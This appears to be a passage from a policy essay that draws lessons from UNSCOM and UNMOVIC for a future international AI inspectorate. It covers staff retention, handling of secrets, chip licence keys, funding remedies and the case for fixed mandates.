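Most of UNSCOM's professional staff left within 16 months of its last inspection, though they had no temptation to leave comparable to the one AI inspectors would face. AI inspectors would probably leave faster, and some would leave before the mandate ended if they knew the end date. Those who joined companies they had inspected would know about competitors' systems and perhaps also how to evade inspection.

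An AI inspectorate would have one advantage over UNMOVIC, because AI companies would keep former inspectors' technical skills up to date at their own expense. Few people outside government laboratories had ever made anthrax in bulk, so UNMOVIC's kind of expertise was rare and faded without use. An AI inspectorate would still lose what its staff had learned on the job, such as how a particular operator's records usually looked and which explanations had turned out to be false.

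### Secrets, and who holds the keys

The UN closed nearly all of UNMOVIC's archive to protect the secrets in it. An AI inspectorate could avoid part of this problem by never holding the most dangerous material. In the scheme Harack and his co-authors describe, a developer's data centre would record a digital fingerprint of each computation. The developer would later reveal the underlying data inside a second data centre, on neutral ground, where software would check it against the fingerprints and the rules. The system would report the result and then delete the data. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) presents such tools as a way to make rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms.

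No existing system does all of this, and an early inspectorate would collect more sensitive information than it wanted. Its files might describe weaknesses in chips, the layout of military data centres and ways to defeat the monitoring equipment. The UN's periods of 30 and 60 years would suit this material poorly. A flaw in one generation of chips may be harmless once those chips have all been scrapped, while a method for training a dangerous model could become more dangerous as cheaper chips let more people use it. Officials would need to review such papers every few years with help from technical experts.

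Abolition could also create a problem that UNMOVIC never had. Some designers want chips to need a regularly renewed digital licence from an outside authority. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip whose licence ran out would drop to 1% of its normal performance. If governments abolished the authority, they would have to choose a new holder for its signing keys, release the chips from control or let them slow down. Splitting the keys among several governments would not solve this, because if every holder had to agree, each could veto the use of the others' computers.

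### Four remedies and their price

The founding treaty could name a successor to receive the body's files, equipment and staff contracts. The Security Council named a recipient for UNSCOM's archive but no operational successor to UNMOVIC. The difficulty would be mostly political, because governments that had trusted one body with their secrets would have to accept another in advance. Andersson Sundén and his co-authors already oppose adding AI to the IAEA's duties. However, naming a successor would do more to preserve files than to retain staff, since most of UNSCOM's experienced staff never joined UNMOVIC.

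An endowment like the one Findlay suggested for UNMOVIC would cost more for an AI inspectorate. Paying sixty engineers $500,000 each would take $30 million a year, two and a half times UNMOVIC's whole budget in 2005. An endowment that paid out 4% a year would have to hold $750 million to cover those salaries alone. A levy on chip sales would be easier to start, but it would have the same weakness as UNMOVIC's oil money, because the inspectorate would lose income if its own rules reduced demand for chips. Any independent fund would also make it harder for governments to close a body that had stopped being useful.

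A permanent agency could keep a list of trained experts like UNMOVIC's even if the inspectorate lapsed. The expense would be in keeping their training current, since Andersson Sundén and his co-authors expect AI capabilities to change on cycles of six to 24 months. UNMOVIC had 380 experts. Retraining that many every two years, in courses of 50, would take about four courses a year, fewer than UNMOVIC ran. Retraining them every six months would take about 15. The agency would also need rules on outside jobs, because many people on the list would work for companies it might inspect.

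UNMOVIC closed without a written final report. An AI treaty could keep the inspectors' powers in force until they had published a technical report listing the chips they could locate, those they could not, and the questions still open. A successor body could start from that report. But inspectors who wanted to keep their jobs, or a government that wanted to keep them in place, might delay it. The treaty would therefore need a deadline, perhaps six months, after which closure could go ahead even if members disagreed with the findings.

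The four measures would preserve knowledge, but none would get inspectors back into a country that had shut them out.

### The case for fixed terms

Governments that would refuse indefinite inspections may accept them for three years. Scher and his co-authors want their treaty to last until advanced AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades, and they admit that the political will for it does not exist. A short trial could show states what inspections reveal and what they cost. When the Council appointed investigators of chemical attacks in Syria, a one-year mandate may have been the most that Russia would allow.

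An end date would also guard against abuse. Baker and his co-authors warn that verification could concentrate information and power, and Ansari cites the danger that oppressive governments could misuse chip registries. If an inspectorate had to win renewal, governments would have a regular chance to stop it from becoming a tool of surveillance.

Changing technology is another argument for a time limit. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, which gives its developer extra duties. Officials can change that figure, but the Act has no formula for updating it automatically, and Ansari describes it as static while the field advances. Rules without a deadline do tend to become outdated. UNMOVIC is also evidence that replacing an institution can improve it, since the Council probably would not have changed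 staffing and intelligence arrangements so thoroughly while UNSCOM was still running.

But that improvement came with a 47-month gap in inspections. Iraq's refusal to admit inspectors accounts for most of the gap, and the Council's year of bargaining for some of it. UNMOVIC also kept redesigning its methods even though no expiry date forced it to. Four months before the Council abolished it, UNMOVIC was developing a less intrusive monitoring system that would use new sensors at critical points, and it had already added the new approach to its training courses.

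The arguments for fixed terms apply more strongly to the rules than to the organisation. A treaty could let its training limits and inspection procedures expire every two years or so, while the staff, the registry and the files carried on. It would still have to specify what happened if members failed to agree on new limits. Letting the old limits lapse would allow one powerful government to end them by refusing to negotiate, while keeping them in force would allow it to preserve an outdated limit. For AI, the risk of an outdated limit seems smaller, because inspectors could go on tracking chips under it, and a break in that record might be impossible to repair.
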